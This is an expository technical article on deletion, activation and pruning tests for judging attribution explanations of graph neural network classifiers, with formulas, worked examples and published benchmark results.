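# Deletion and Node-Ordering Tests of Explanations for Graph Classifiers

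## Graph classifiers, attributions and the idea of testing by removal

Deletion and node-ordering tests check explanations of neural networks that classify graphs. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. For example, a molecule can be represented as a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges, and a graph classifier might predict whether the molecule causes mutations. The classifier gives no reasons for its prediction, so an attribution method, or explainer, tries to score each atom or bond by how much it contributed. To test these scores, an experimenter removes parts of the graph in the order of their scores, or adds them to an empty graph in that order, and records what happens to the prediction.

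### From a graph to one prediction

A graph $G$ has a set of nodes $V$, a set of edges $E$ and a matrix $X$ of node features, with one row of numbers per node. For a molecule, the row typically encodes the type of atom. The adjacency matrix $A$ has $A_{uv}=1$ if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, and $A_{uv}=0$ otherwise. If edges have no direction, message passing treats each one as two arcs, one in each direction.

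A graph neural network (GNN) starts from the feature rows and updates them layer by layer. In every layer each node receives a message from each neighbour, merges the messages and computes a new state. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, give a formula for one layer that covers the common designs. Slightly simplified, it reads

$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\phi\Big(h_v^{(l)},\ \bigoplus_{u\in N(v)} c_{uv}\,\psi\big(h_u^{(l)}\big)\Big).$$

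Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the state of node $v$ after $l$ layers, $h_v^{(0)}$ is its row in $X$, and $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours of $v$. The function $\psi$ turns a neighbour's state into a message, and the coefficient $c_{uv}$ weights that message. The aggregator $\bigoplus$ merges the weighted messages (by sum, mean or maximum), and $\phi$ computes the new state. After $k$ layers, a node's state can depend on anything within $k$ steps of it.

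Three architectures recur in work on deletion tests, and for this subject the coefficient is the main difference between them. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, scales each message by the degrees of the two nodes it links:

$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{u\in N(v)\cup\{v\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}\,W^{(l)}h_u^{(l)}\Big).$$

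Every node also sends a message to itself, so $\tilde d_v$ is the number of neighbours plus one. The matrix $W^{(l)}$ is learned, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function.

The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, drops the scaling and takes a plain sum:

$$h_v^{(l+1)}=\mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\Big(\big(1+\epsilon^{(l)}\big)h_v^{(l)}+\sum_{u\in N(v)}h_u^{(l)}\Big),$$

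where MLP stands for a multi-layer perceptron, a small ordinary neural network, and $\epsilon^{(l)}$ is a fixed or learned number. The sum preserves counts. A mean cannot distinguish a node with one carbon and one oxygen neighbour from a node with two of each, and a maximum also ignores how often a neighbour type occurs.

GATv2 learns its weights from the node states themselves. In *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?* (2021), Brody, Alon and Yahav compute a score for each neighbour and normalise the scores over the neighbourhood:

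$$e_{vu}=a^{\top}\,\mathrm{LeakyReLU}\big(W[h_v\,\|\,h_u]\big),\qquad \alpha_{vu}=\frac{\exp(e_{vu})}{\sum_{k\in N(v)}\exp(e_{vk})}.$$

The double bar joins two vectors end to end, $a$ and $W$ are learned, and LeakyReLU is a nonlinear function that shrinks negative values. To compute the new state of $v$, the network sums its neighbours' transformed states, each weighted by $\alpha_{vu}$, and applies a nonlinearity to the sum. The older graph attention network, GAT, applied $a$ before LeakyReLU. Brody and colleagues proved that this forces all nodes to rank potential neighbours in the same order, a restriction GATv2 removes.

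For example, suppose node $v$ has three neighbours, and one of them, $u$, has no other connection. In a GCN, the message from $u$ to $v$ has weight $1/\sqrt{2\cdot4}\approx0.35$. If $u$ were the only neighbour of $v$, the weight would be $1/\sqrt{2\cdot2}=0.5$. In GATv2, ignoring self-connections, the three neighbours share a total weight of 1, and a lone neighbour gets all of it. In GIN, the weight is 1 in both cases. So in GCN and GATv2 the influence of one edge depends on which other edges are present, which complicates any test that removes edges.

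The layers produce one state per node, but a graph classifier must make one prediction per graph. A readout function therefore pools the final node states into a single vector, usually by taking their sum, mean or maximum, so the numbering of the nodes does not affect the result. The original GIN pools the states of every layer and concatenates the results. A small network then turns the pooled vector into one raw score per class, called a logit, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

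### Attributions and explainers

An attribution is specific to one trained classifier, one graph and one target class, normally the predicted class. Most explainers score nodes or edges. *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* (Schnake, Eberle et al., 2020) argues that neither is always enough. Most neural networks receive their input at the first layer, but a GNN uses the graph's edges at every layer to determine which nodes exchange messages. A score derived from the initial features may therefore reflect only a node's role in the first layer, and it doesn't show whether the node matters by itself or through its connections. The paper scores walks instead. In a three-layer network, the walk $J\to K\to L\to M$ represents information that starts at $J$, passes through $K$ and $L$, and reaches $M$ in the last layer.

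Comparing explainers that score edges with explainers that score nodes requires a conversion. In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2023) turn edge scores into node scores by averaging over the edges that meet at each node, and they acknowledge that this loses information. For example, an atom with one decisive bond and three irrelevant ones, scored 1, 0, 0 and 0, gets the same node score as an atom whose four bonds each score 0.25.

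Gradient methods, one kind of explainer, measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each input. The simplest ones fail where the output has levelled off, because the gradient there is close to zero even for inputs that matter. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, adds up the gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) goes backwards through the network and shares out the output score. Bach and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divide the relevance $R_j$ of each neuron among the neurons $i$ that feed it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

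$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}z_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

The total stays constant from layer to layer, so the input scores add up to the prediction, apart from what bias terms and numerical stabilisers absorb. GNN-LRP, by Schnake and colleagues, nests this step along each walk.

Other explainers search for a part of the graph that matters. Ying and colleagues (2019) knew of no earlier method for explaining GNNs when they introduced *GNNExplainer*. It gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1 and tunes the weights separately for each graph, to preserve the original prediction while keeping the selection small. PGExplainer has a similar goal, but it trains one small network for the whole dataset to predict an edge's importance from the final states of its two end nodes. SubgraphX returns a connected group of nodes. It explores candidate subgraphs with a tree search and rates them by an approximate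 Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much a member adds to a coalition. Scores on nodes or edges can be turned into an explanation subgraph by choosing a cut-off, but a SubgraphX result contains no ranking of edges.

### Datasets, ground truth and faithfulness

Three datasets recur in this literature, and the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes them all. The first, BA-2motifs, is synthetic. Each graph has a random network from the Barabási–Albert model, in which new nodes tend to attach to well-connected ones, attached to either a five-node "house" (a square with a triangular roof) or a five-node cycle. The attached motif determines the label. All nodes have identical features, so a classifier can use only the graph's structure.

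MUTAG is a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. Chemists associate the effect with carbon rings and with NO₂ groups (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms). The similarly named Mutagenicity is a separate dataset.

Graph-SST2 consists of sentences labeled as positive or negative in sentiment. Each sentence is a graph whose nodes are its words and whose edges come from a grammatical parser. Yuan and colleagues took the node features, 768 numbers per word, from the language model BERT. The training set has 67,349 graphs with about ten nodes on average, and a two-layer GCN classifies 89.2% of the graphs correctly. BERT normally computes a word's vector from the whole sentence, so the features of the remaining nodes may still contain information about a word after a test removes it.

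A natural way to check an explanation of a BA-2motifs prediction is to see whether it highlights the motif. This measures plausibility, the match between an explanation and what people expect or have annotated. Longa and colleagues compute it as the area under the ROC curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen motif node scores higher than a randomly chosen node outside the motif. Plausibility differs from faithfulness, which is how well the explanation describes what the model itself relies on.

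Measuring plausibility requires a ground truth, which most real datasets lack. For molecules, establishing one takes expert knowledge, which is often incomplete and describes the chemistry rather than the patterns a particular network learned in training. Yuan and colleagues treat even planted motifs as approximations of the ground truth, because a trained GNN may not make its predictions in the way the dataset's designers intended.

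A planted motif is some evidence of what a classifier uses. A classifier that is accurate on new graphs must respond to some difference between the classes, and in BA-2motifs the designers put that difference in the motif. But the classifier may respond to only a small part of the motif. A house is a five-node cycle with one extra edge across it, so a network could separate the classes by detecting the triangle that edge creates or, if the base graphs all have the same number of edges, by a quantity that tracks the total edge count. An explainer that marked all five nodes of the house would then get a perfect plausibility score while misdescribing the model. A program that searched for houses without using the classifier at all would get the same score.

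A faithful explanation can also look wrong. Bach and colleagues found that, for networks trained on handwritten digits, the blank area at the top of a "4" was strong evidence for that digit, because a stroke there would make it a "9". An evaluation that required all the relevance to lie on the ink would have penalised a correct explanation of the network. For this reason, they chose not to judge explanations against outlines of the digits.

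### Pixel-flipping and its transfer to graphs

Bach and colleagues instead used a test now known as pixel-flipping, which needs no annotation. They took images of handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and coded white pixels as −1 and black pixels as 1, so that multiplying a pixel by −1 flips its colour. On the test images of threes and fours (1,011 and 983 respectively), they flipped the pixels with the highest LRP scores first and tracked the network's output for the correct digit. The output dropped sharply, whereas it declined only slowly when they started with the pixels whose scores were closest to zero. Flipping the highest-scoring blank pixels of a "3" also turned it into an "8".

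The experiment compares the two orders because any network will eventually fail if enough of its input changes. A falling curve from one order therefore means little on its own.

Flipping suits images that are almost purely black and white. For photographs Bach and colleagues foresaw trouble, since a grey box hides a flower well but a grey road badly. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), Samek, Binder and colleagues replaced square regions of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, most relevant region first, and condensed the resulting curve into one number, the area over the perturbation curve:

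$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\Big\langle\sum_{k=0}^{L}f\big(x^{(0)}\big)-f\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big\rangle.$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $f$ is the classifier's score for the class, $L$ is the number of replacements, and the angle brackets denote an average over images. A ranking that puts the influential regions first makes the score fall early and gives a larger area. Samek and colleagues replaced 100 regions in each of 5,040 images from three photographic datasets and used a random order as the baseline. LRP had the largest area on all three datasets. Heatmaps from plain gradients did worse than the random order on one dataset, which the classifier had not been trained on.

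Node-ordering tests apply this procedure to graphs by removing nodes instead of pixels, while fidelity scores remove or keep a whole explanation subgraph in one step. Neither adaptation is straightforward, because deleting a node changes the structure of the graph, whereas altering pixels leaves an image's size and layout intact. The node's edges are deleted with it, which changes its neighbours' degrees and leaves the readout with fewer states to pool. Blanking out the node's features instead would keep its edges, which may be what the classifier responds to. Di Mauro and colleagues point out that "removal" of an edge can also refer to more than one operation inside the network.

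Deletion tests also have difficulty with absent structure. A white pixel has a value, a relevance score and a place in the flipping order, which is how the relevance of the gap at the top of the "4" was found. A missing edge has none of these in the usual graph attribution. If a classifier recognises the cycle in BA-2motifs by the lack of an edge across it, no sequence of deletions can test this directly, because there is no edge there to delete.

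Graphs are also small. One region in the photographs covered 0.157% of the image, so the output could change gradually. In an average Graph-SST2 sentence, deleting one word removes about a tenth of the nodes, and after a few deletions the classifier receives only a fragment of the sentence.

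## How node-ordering tests work

In the paper that introduced GNN-LRP, Schnake and colleagues adapted pixel-flipping to graphs and called the result node-flipping. The test turns an attribution into a node order, runs the classifier on the partial graphs that this order produces, and averages the outputs into one number.

An experimenter can use a node order in three ways. An activation test starts from an empty graph and adds the most relevant nodes first, so a good order raises the output early. A pruning test starts from the full graph and removes the least relevant nodes first, so a good order barely changes the output until late in the sequence. A deletion test also starts from the full graph but removes the most relevant nodes first, so a good order changes the output quickly. Schnake and colleagues ran activation and pruning tests. Work on images often calls the deletion order "most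 relevant first" (MoRF) and the pruning order "least relevant first" (LeRF), as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) does.

### Building the order

If an explainer gives one score per node, an experimenter can simply sort the nodes. Scores for edges or walks don't rank the nodes directly. Schnake and colleagues therefore begin by estimating how much any set of nodes $S$ contributes to the prediction. The estimate $R(S)$ is a sum of scores, and its form depends on what the explainer scores:

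$$R(S)=\sum_{v\in S}R_v\ \ \text{(nodes)},\qquad R(S)=\sum_{e\subseteq S}R_e\ \ \text{(edges)},\qquad R(S)=\sum_{w\subseteq S}R_w\ \ \text{(walks)}.$$

An edge counts only if both of its endpoints are in $S$, and a walk counts only if all of its nodes are in $S$. The estimate for the empty graph is zero. If the attributions sum to the classifier's output, as they are meant to in LRP, the estimate for the full graph equals that output.

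The next step is to find an order in which these estimates rise quickly (for activation) or stay close to the full value (for pruning). Trying every order is hopeless, since a graph with 25 nodes has about $1.6\times10^{25}$ of them. Schnake and colleagues use a greedy search instead, which makes the best single move at each step and never revisits it. If $S$ is the set of nodes currently present and $G$ is the full graph, the activation rule adds the node

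$$v^{*}=\arg\max_{v\notin S}\,R(S\cup\{v\}),$$

and the pruning rule removes the node

$$v^{*}=\arg\min_{v\in S}\,\big|R(G)-R(S\setminus\{v\})\big|.$$

For 25 nodes this takes 25 + 24 + … + 1 = 325 estimates. Neither rule runs the classifier on a partial graph. The attribution alone determines the order, so the classifier's later outputs can be used to test the attribution.

With node scores, the activation rule is the same as sorting from highest to lowest. The pruning rule removes, at each step, the node that keeps the total relevance removed so far closest to zero. If three nodes have scores 1, 2 and −3, the rule first removes the node with score 1. Removing the 2 next would bring the removed total to 3, whereas removing the −3 would bring it to −2, so the −3 goes next. Sorting the same scores by absolute value would put the 2 before the −3.

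### From the order to a score

The classifier makes a prediction after each node is added or removed. Schnake and colleagues plot its output in the activation test and the absolute change in its output in the pruning test. For each test, they average the plots over many graphs and take the mean of the plotted values, which they call the area under the flipping curve (AUFC).

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, gave the two areas separate names and explicit formulas. For a graph with $M$ nodes, the area under the activation curve is

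$$\mathrm{AUAC}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}f\big(\{m^{(1)},\dots,m^{(i)}\}\big),$$

where $m^{(1)}$ is the node added first, and the area under the pruning curve is

$$\mathrm{AUPC}=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\Big|f\big(G\setminus\{m^{(1)},\dots,m^{(i)}\}\big)-f(G)\Big|,$$

where $m^{(1)}$ is the node removed first. A higher AUAC is better, and so is a lower AUPC. The function $f$ is the classifier's output for one class. Xiong and colleagues use the correct label. For a misclassified graph this is not the predicted class, so the experimenter has to make sure that the attribution explains the same class that the test measures.

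The last term of each sum is the same for every node order. AUAC ends with $f(G)$, and AUPC ends with the change from the full graph to the empty one. In a ten-node graph, this fixes one term in ten for every explainer. AUPC also needs an output for the empty graph. A mean readout over no nodes is undefined, so the software has to supply a value by convention. That value shifts all explainers' scores equally, so it does not affect their ranking.

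The choice between logits and probabilities matters more. Logits have no upper limit, so a few graphs with large outputs can dominate the average. Probabilities put all graphs on one scale, but when the classifier is very confident, a large fall in the logit may barely lower a probability of 0.999.

Papers report the results of deletion tests in two ways. Some give the mean drop in output, where larger is better. Others, such as *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), give the area under the output curve, where smaller is better. Neither number shows the shape of the curve. In an experiment on image classifiers in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), integrated gradients produced by far the fastest initial fall in output, but the output then levelled off. The ranking of explainers could therefore depend on whether such a test is stopped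 early or run to the end.

Tests on images also require a replacement value for the deleted pixels, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) warns that the curves depend on it. Deleting a node needs no such value, but removal can still be implemented in more than one way inside a GNN. Di Mauro and colleagues obtained different deletion areas from the same edge ranking under two removal operations. The partial graphs may also differ greatly from the training data.

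### A four-node example

In a simple example, a graph has nodes A, B, C and D. The classifier adds 3 to its output if A and B are both present, and adds 1 if C is present. D has no effect. The full graph gives 4 and the empty graph gives 0.

The table compares two orders, each written from most to least relevant. The last column gives the mean score over all 24 possible orders, which is the expected score of a random order.

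| Test | Order A, B, C, D | Order A, C, B, D | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation: output after each addition | 0, 3, 4, 4 | 0, 1, 4, 4 | |
| AUAC (higher is better) | 2.75 | 2.25 | 1.875 |
| Pruning: change after each removal | 0, 1, 4, 4 | 0, 3, 4, 4 | |
| AUPC (lower is better) | 2.25 | 2.75 | 3.125 |
| Deletion: drop after each removal | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3, 4, 4, 4 | |
| Mean drop (higher is better) | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.125 |

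Both orders beat random ordering on all three tests, but which one is better depends on the test. A, B, C, D does better on activation and pruning because it keeps A and B together, and the pair produces most of the output. A, C, B, D does better on deletion because removing A already loses the pair's 3 points. Removing B next would change nothing, while removing C next takes away the last remaining point.

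Activation and pruning agree here for a general reason. Suppose that both tests use one fixed order, and let $S_i$ be the set of its $i$ most relevant nodes. Activation visits $S_1, S_2,\dots,S_M=G$. Pruning removes nodes from the other end of the order, so it visits $S_{M-1},\dots,S_1,S_0=\varnothing$. Apart from the two endpoints, these are the same graphs in reverse. Therefore

$$\mathrm{AUPC}=\frac1M\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\big|f(S_i)-f(G)\big|.$$

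If no intermediate output exceeds $f(G)$, every term inside the bars is zero or negative, and

$$\mathrm{AUPC}=f(G)-\frac1M\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}f(S_i).$$

The sum on the right has the same terms as the sum in AUAC, except that it includes $f(\varnothing)$ and leaves out $f(G)$. It therefore equals $M\cdot\mathrm{AUAC}-f(G)+f(\varnothing)$, which gives

$$\mathrm{AUPC}=f(G)-\mathrm{AUAC}+\frac{f(G)-f(\varnothing)}{M}.$$

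For the order A, B, C, D this is 4 − 2.75 + 1 = 2.25, as in the table. For a given classifier and graph, everything on the right except AUAC is constant. Any change of order that raises AUAC therefore lowers AUPC by the same amount, so running both tests on the same order gives no more information than running one.

*Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) reports an example of this for BERT on 170 movie-review sentences, adding or removing words instead of nodes. LRP gave a single order, and its best area was 6.49 both for adding the most relevant words first and for removing the least relevant first. These areas average the output itself, without absolute values, so the match holds even if an intermediate output exceeds the final one.

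Such an overshoot breaks the link when AUPC uses the absolute value. Suppose that D, instead of having no effect, lowers the output by 1, so that the full graph gives 3. The order A, B, C, D then produces 0, 3, 4 and 3, for an AUAC of 2.5. Swapping the last two nodes produces 0, 3, 2 and 3, for an AUAC of 2. Both orders have an AUPC of 1.75, because outputs of 4 and 2 are equally far from 3. Overshoots can be expected wherever part of a graph is evidence against the class, such as a negative word in a positive sentence.

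Deletion has no such link to activation, because it runs the classifier on the graph that remains after the top nodes are removed. In the four-node graph, deletion uses {B, C, D}, {C, D} and {D}, while activation uses {A}, {A, B} and {A, B, C}. The two tests would agree if each node contributed a fixed amount regardless of the others. Removing a set of nodes would then lower the output by exactly as much as adding it to an empty graph raises it, and the mean deletion drop would equal AUAC minus $f(\varnothing)$. When activation and deletion favour different orders, as here, the nodes must interact. Message passing makes such interactions common, so the best node order for one test may not be the best for the other.

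### What the greedy rule does to the score

So far, we have taken the node orders as given. In practice, an attribution and an ordering rule produce them, and either can cause a poor score.

Suppose an explainer describes the four-node classifier perfectly at the level of walks. The walks between neighbours A and B have a total relevance of 3, a walk that stays at C has relevance 1, and all other walks have relevance 0. The greedy activation rule first compares single nodes. Neither A nor B alone contains a relevant walk, because the walks between them need both nodes. C alone has an estimate of 1, so the rule picks C first. A, B and D are then tied, as none of them adds anything yet. If the rule picks A or B next, the order is C, A, B, D (or C, B, A, D) and the AUAC is 2.5. If it picks D next, the AUAC is 1.75. With random tie-breaking, the average is 2.25.

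A cruder explainer might score only nodes and split the joint contribution evenly, giving A and B 1.5 each, C 1 and D 0. Sorting the nodes by score gives the order A, B, C, D or B, A, C, D, and either order has an AUAC of 2.75, the best possible. The cruder explanation does not show that A and B matter only together, yet it scores higher than the exact one.

Given the same exact attribution, the pruning rule reaches the best possible AUPC of 2.25. Starting from the full graph, it estimates that removing D would lower the output by 0, removing C by 1, and removing A or B by 3, so it removes D first and then C. In a pair like A and B, each node contributes to the output only when the other is present. Activation starts with almost all nodes absent, so its greedy rule tends to undervalue such nodes. Because the two rules can produce different orders from the same walk scores, the formula linking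 AUAC and AUPC no longer applies across the two tests.

Schnake and colleagues recognised that a greedy search may understate the performance of methods that score walks, since adding one node at a time cannot find a group of mutually relevant nodes. They therefore replace the greedy step at regular intervals with a coarser one that picks a node by its marginal score. If node A's marginal score includes the walks it shares with node B, A can be added before B. How much this helps will depend on how often they use the coarser step.

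### The first results

Schnake and colleagues applied the two tests to seven models, including networks for molecules and images. Two are most relevant to graph classification. The first is a two-layer GIN trained on synthetic graphs with 20 nodes and no informative node features. In one class, each new node attaches to a single existing node, usually a well-connected one. Graphs in the other class have a few extra edges and more evenly spread connections. The GIN classified more than 95% of these graphs correctly. The second is a GCN that predicts the sentiment of sentences from their grammatical structure with about 77% accuracy.

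The table lists the AUFC scores. GNN-GI is a simpler variant of GNN-LRP that also scores walks but multiplies gradients by inputs instead of using LRP.

| Explainer | Synthetic GIN, activation (higher is better) | Synthetic GIN, pruning (lower is better) | Sentiment GCN, activation (higher is better) | Sentiment GCN, pruning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNN-LRP (walks) | 3.92 | 2.85 | 20.05 | 20.12 |
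| GNNExplainer (edges) | 3.81 | 3.05 | 20.23 | 20.37 |
| GNN-GI (walks) | 3.23 | 3.22 | 19.95 | 20.72 |
| LRP (nodes) | 3.60 | 3.20 | 19.58 | 21.16 |
| Gradient × input (nodes) | 2.96 | 3.96 | 19.34 | 21.43 |
| Random order | 1.39 | 4.89 | 15.27 | 22.89 |

GNN-LRP has the best score in three of the four columns, but GNNExplainer leads on sentiment activation by 20.23 to 20.05. Schnake and colleagues' conclusion that GNN-LRP was "systematically the best method" in their benchmark is therefore fair for most columns but not for that one. The gaps between the top methods are also small. On the synthetic GIN, GNN-LRP beats GNNExplainer by 0.11 in activation, while both are more than 2.4 above the random order. The published scores include no measure of spread, so a reader cannot tell whether a gap of 0.11 would hold for a new sample of graphs or a retrained network.

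The gap between an explainer's order and a random order is much more convincing, though not every explainer beats a random order. On a third network for the same synthetic task, gradient × input on nodes scored −0.87 in activation, compared with 0.04 for a random order, and it also did worse than the random order in pruning.

The most informative comparison may be between GNN-LRP and node-level LRP, because the two explanations contain the same relevance at different levels of detail. Summing the GNN-LRP relevance of all walks that start at a node gives that node's LRP score. Moving from nodes to walks raised the activation score from 3.60 to 3.92 on the synthetic GIN and from 19.58 to 20.05 on the sentiment task. Schnake and colleagues attribute the advantage on sentiment to combinations of words, such as a negation and the word it negates. The extra detail helped in these experiments despite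 the greedy search, although it made the activation score worse in the four-node example. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the attribution, because the walk scores are also used in a more refined ordering rule.

### Counting walks that leave the subgraph

Ordering nodes by walk scores was slow at first because the number of walks inside a subgraph grows exponentially with the number of layers, and the greedy rule needs hundreds of subgraph estimates per graph. Xiong and colleagues sped it up with a method called sGNN-LRP. The method works backwards through the network, adding up the relevance arriving from all nodes of the subgraph at each layer before moving on to the next. This gives the same sum as listing the walks one by one, but the computation time grows only linearly with depth. For five-node subgraphs of BA-2motifs and a seven-layer GIN, it fell from 142 seconds to about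 10 milliseconds.

They also changed what the estimate measures. In their view, a subgraph is important if the model makes almost the same prediction from the subgraph alone, and a drastically different one when the subgraph is missing. The original estimate ignores every walk that steps outside the subgraph even once, so it captures only the first of these properties. Xiong and colleagues therefore let such walks count at a discount $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

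$$R_\alpha(S)=\sum_{w\ \text{visits}\ S}\alpha^{\,n_{\text{out}}(w)}\,R_w.$$

Here $n_{\text{out}}(w)$ is the number of positions at which the walk $w$ is outside $S$. A walk that never enters $S$ doesn't count. With $\alpha=0$ only walks entirely inside $S$ remain (taking $0^0$ as 1), which gives the original estimate. With $\alpha=1$ every walk that touches $S$ counts in full.

The discount can solve the problem of nodes that matter only jointly. In the four-node example, assume a one-layer network, so that a walk between A and B has just two positions. With A alone in the set, one position is outside, and the estimate is $3\alpha$ instead of 0. C still has an estimate of 1. So A (or B, which is tied with it) comes first once $\alpha$ exceeds 1/3. After A, adding B gives an estimate of 3 and adding C gives $3\alpha+1$, so B comes second only if $\alpha$ is below 2/3. The activation score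 therefore depends on $\alpha$ as follows:

| Discount | Order (A and B are interchangeable) | AUAC |
|---|---|---|
| α between 0 and 1/3 | C, A, B, D | 2.5 |
| α between 1/3 and 2/3 | A, B, C, D | 2.75 |
| α above 2/3 | A, C, B, D | 2.25 |

A discount factor that is too large also causes an error. The rule counts most of the value of the pair A and B when it adds A, so adding B yields little further gain, and the rule selects C instead. All three scores come from the same walk relevances, and only the ordering rule differs.

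Xiong and colleagues first varied $\alpha$ on BA-2motifs, where they could compare the node order with the planted motif. They measured how often the top five nodes were exactly the five motif nodes, along with the area under the ROC curve. The best results came at $\alpha$ close to 0. They expected this because the nodes outside the motif are random and walks through them carry no useful information. This experiment measures plausibility and doesn't use the classifier's output on partial graphs, so it doesn't show which $\alpha$ gives the best AUAC or AUPC.

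For those scores, they used MUTAG with a three-layer GIN and Graph-SST2 with a three-layer GCN. They ran activation and pruning tests on each dataset and reported its two classes separately, giving eight comparisons. The baselines were GNNExplainer, a gradient heatmap and class activation mapping, which scores nodes from the network's final layer. For GNNExplainer, $\alpha$ was instead the weight given to an edge with only one end in the subgraph. In several comparisons, $\alpha=0$ was not the best setting for sGNN-LRP. With $\alpha$ optimised for each method, sGNN-LRP performed best in six of the eight.

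### What tuning does to the comparison

Xiong and colleagues chose the best $\alpha$ from the same curves they then used to compare the methods, and left a procedure for choosing it to future work. Selecting the best point can never lower a method's score relative to $\alpha=0$. Some of the gain may be real, because a suitable discount can correct the greedy rule's failure to account for joint effects, but some may be luck. Even a setting that only reshuffled the nodes would appear useful if someone tried ten values and reported the best one. This risk is greater on MUTAG, where only 80 of the 188 molecules were left after training, than on Graph-SST2, which has tens of thousands of sentences.

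The procedure is fair between sGNN-LRP and GNNExplainer, since both have a discount to tune, but less fair to the heatmap and class activation mapping, which have none. The six wins suggest that some setting of sGNN-LRP orders nodes better on these data than the other methods do at their best settings. They don't show how well sGNN-LRP would do for a user who must fix $\alpha$ in advance. Measuring that would require choosing $\alpha$ on one set of graphs and reporting scores on another, ideally next to the scores for $\alpha=0$.

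AUAC and AUPC for the predicted class can be computed without annotations, so a user may also be tempted to tune $\alpha$ on the graph being explained, or to skip the attribution and search directly for the best-scoring order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) takes the second approach. It defines the best ranking as the permutation that optimises the area under the insertion curve (another name for the activation curve), the area under the deletion curve, or a combination of the two. It shows that, under a monotonicity assumption, this ranking also contains the best subset of every size.

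Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. In the four-node example, the best single node is C, with an output of 1, but the best pair is A and B, with an output of 3. No ranking can put C first and also have A and B as its first two nodes. An order optimised for the area may still be a useful explanation, but its area is no longer independent evidence of its quality.

### How later work uses these tests

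Later papers have kept the basic procedure but changed the node order, the output measured or the way results are summarised. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) applied activation and pruning tests to text models and to graph transformers, networks in which nodes exchange information through attention. Its activation test orders nodes by signed relevance and measures the probability of the correct class, while its pruning test orders them by absolute relevance and measures the squared change in the logits. These choices considerably weaken the link between the two scores. On BACE, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they inhibit a particular enzyme, gradient × input did better than a random order in activation (0.646 against 0.624) but worse in pruning (2.06 against 1.95, where lower is better). The two tests could not disagree in this way if they shared one fixed order and one output scale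 and there were no overshoot.

*Towards Symbolic XAI* deliberately separated the removal and addition orders. Its method, SymbXAI, uses one set of scores to predict the effect of removing words and another for adding them, and builds each sequence with a similar greedy search. On the movie-review sentences, its best areas were 6.71 for removal and 6.68 for addition, both above LRP's 6.49. As with GNN-LRP, part of this lead may come from reconsidering the remaining words at every step, while LRP's scores were simply sorted.

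Researchers have also used these curves outside graph classification. *Evaluating Neighbor Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) deletes a node's neighbours in ascending or descending order of importance and tracks the node's predicted class. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) applies deletion tests to a graph-based model of the Earth system. That model predicts physical quantities and has no class score, so the test records how much the prediction changes. Besides random orders, *GNN-VIEW* includes a harder baseline that removes the input fields with the largest values first. An attribution that merely pointed to large inputs would probably beat a random order, but it would not beat this baseline.

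Two other papers build the random baseline into the score. *Evaluating Link Prediction Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) measures the area between an explainer's curve and the random-order curve, relative to the largest possible improvement over the random curve. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues benchmark explanations of predictions about nodes and edges. They delete edges in the explainer's order until the prediction changes or they have deleted 100 edges, then repeat this with random orders. Their score, pertinence, is the share of steps at which the explainer's order has lowered the output further than the random order.

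Pertinence puts all models on the same scale from 0 to 1, but it ignores the size of each difference and counts ties as failures. In the four-node example, deleting either A or B first lowers the output from 4 to 1. An order that starts with A therefore scores nothing for that step against one that starts with B, although no first deletion is better. Because of such ties, Nerini and colleagues caution that a pertinence below 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean an explainer is worse than random. GraphMask, an explainer that learns which edges a network doesn't need, scored 0.43 for edges in node classification.

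Some follow-up work relies on other tests. In *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2023) developed a fast way to find the most relevant walks and evaluated it by how many known infection chains and motif edges it recovered. They tested it mainly on a simulated epidemic with 1,000 people, where the true chain of infection was among the top five walks about 94% of the time. A node order would have summarized such an explanation poorly because it doesn't show who infected whom.

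## Fidelity scores for an explanation of fixed size

A chemist who asks why a classifier called a molecule mutagenic usually wants a short list of atoms or bonds, and a complete ranking is more than they need. An experimenter can produce such a list by cutting the ranking at a chosen size and treating the top part as the explanation subgraph $S$. Besides the prediction for the full graph $G$, testing it takes two runs of the classifier: one on the graph without the explanation, $G\setminus S$, and one on the explanation alone. The results give two fidelity scores:

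$$\mathrm{Fid}^+=f(G)-f(G\setminus S),\qquad \mathrm{Fid}^-=f(G)-f(S).$$

A high Fid+ means the prediction fails without the explanation, so the explanation is necessary. A low Fid− means the explanation alone preserves the prediction, so it is sufficient. If $S$ contains the top $k$ nodes, Fid+ is the drop after $k$ steps of the deletion test, and Fid− is the remaining gap between the activation test's output and the full output after $k$ steps.

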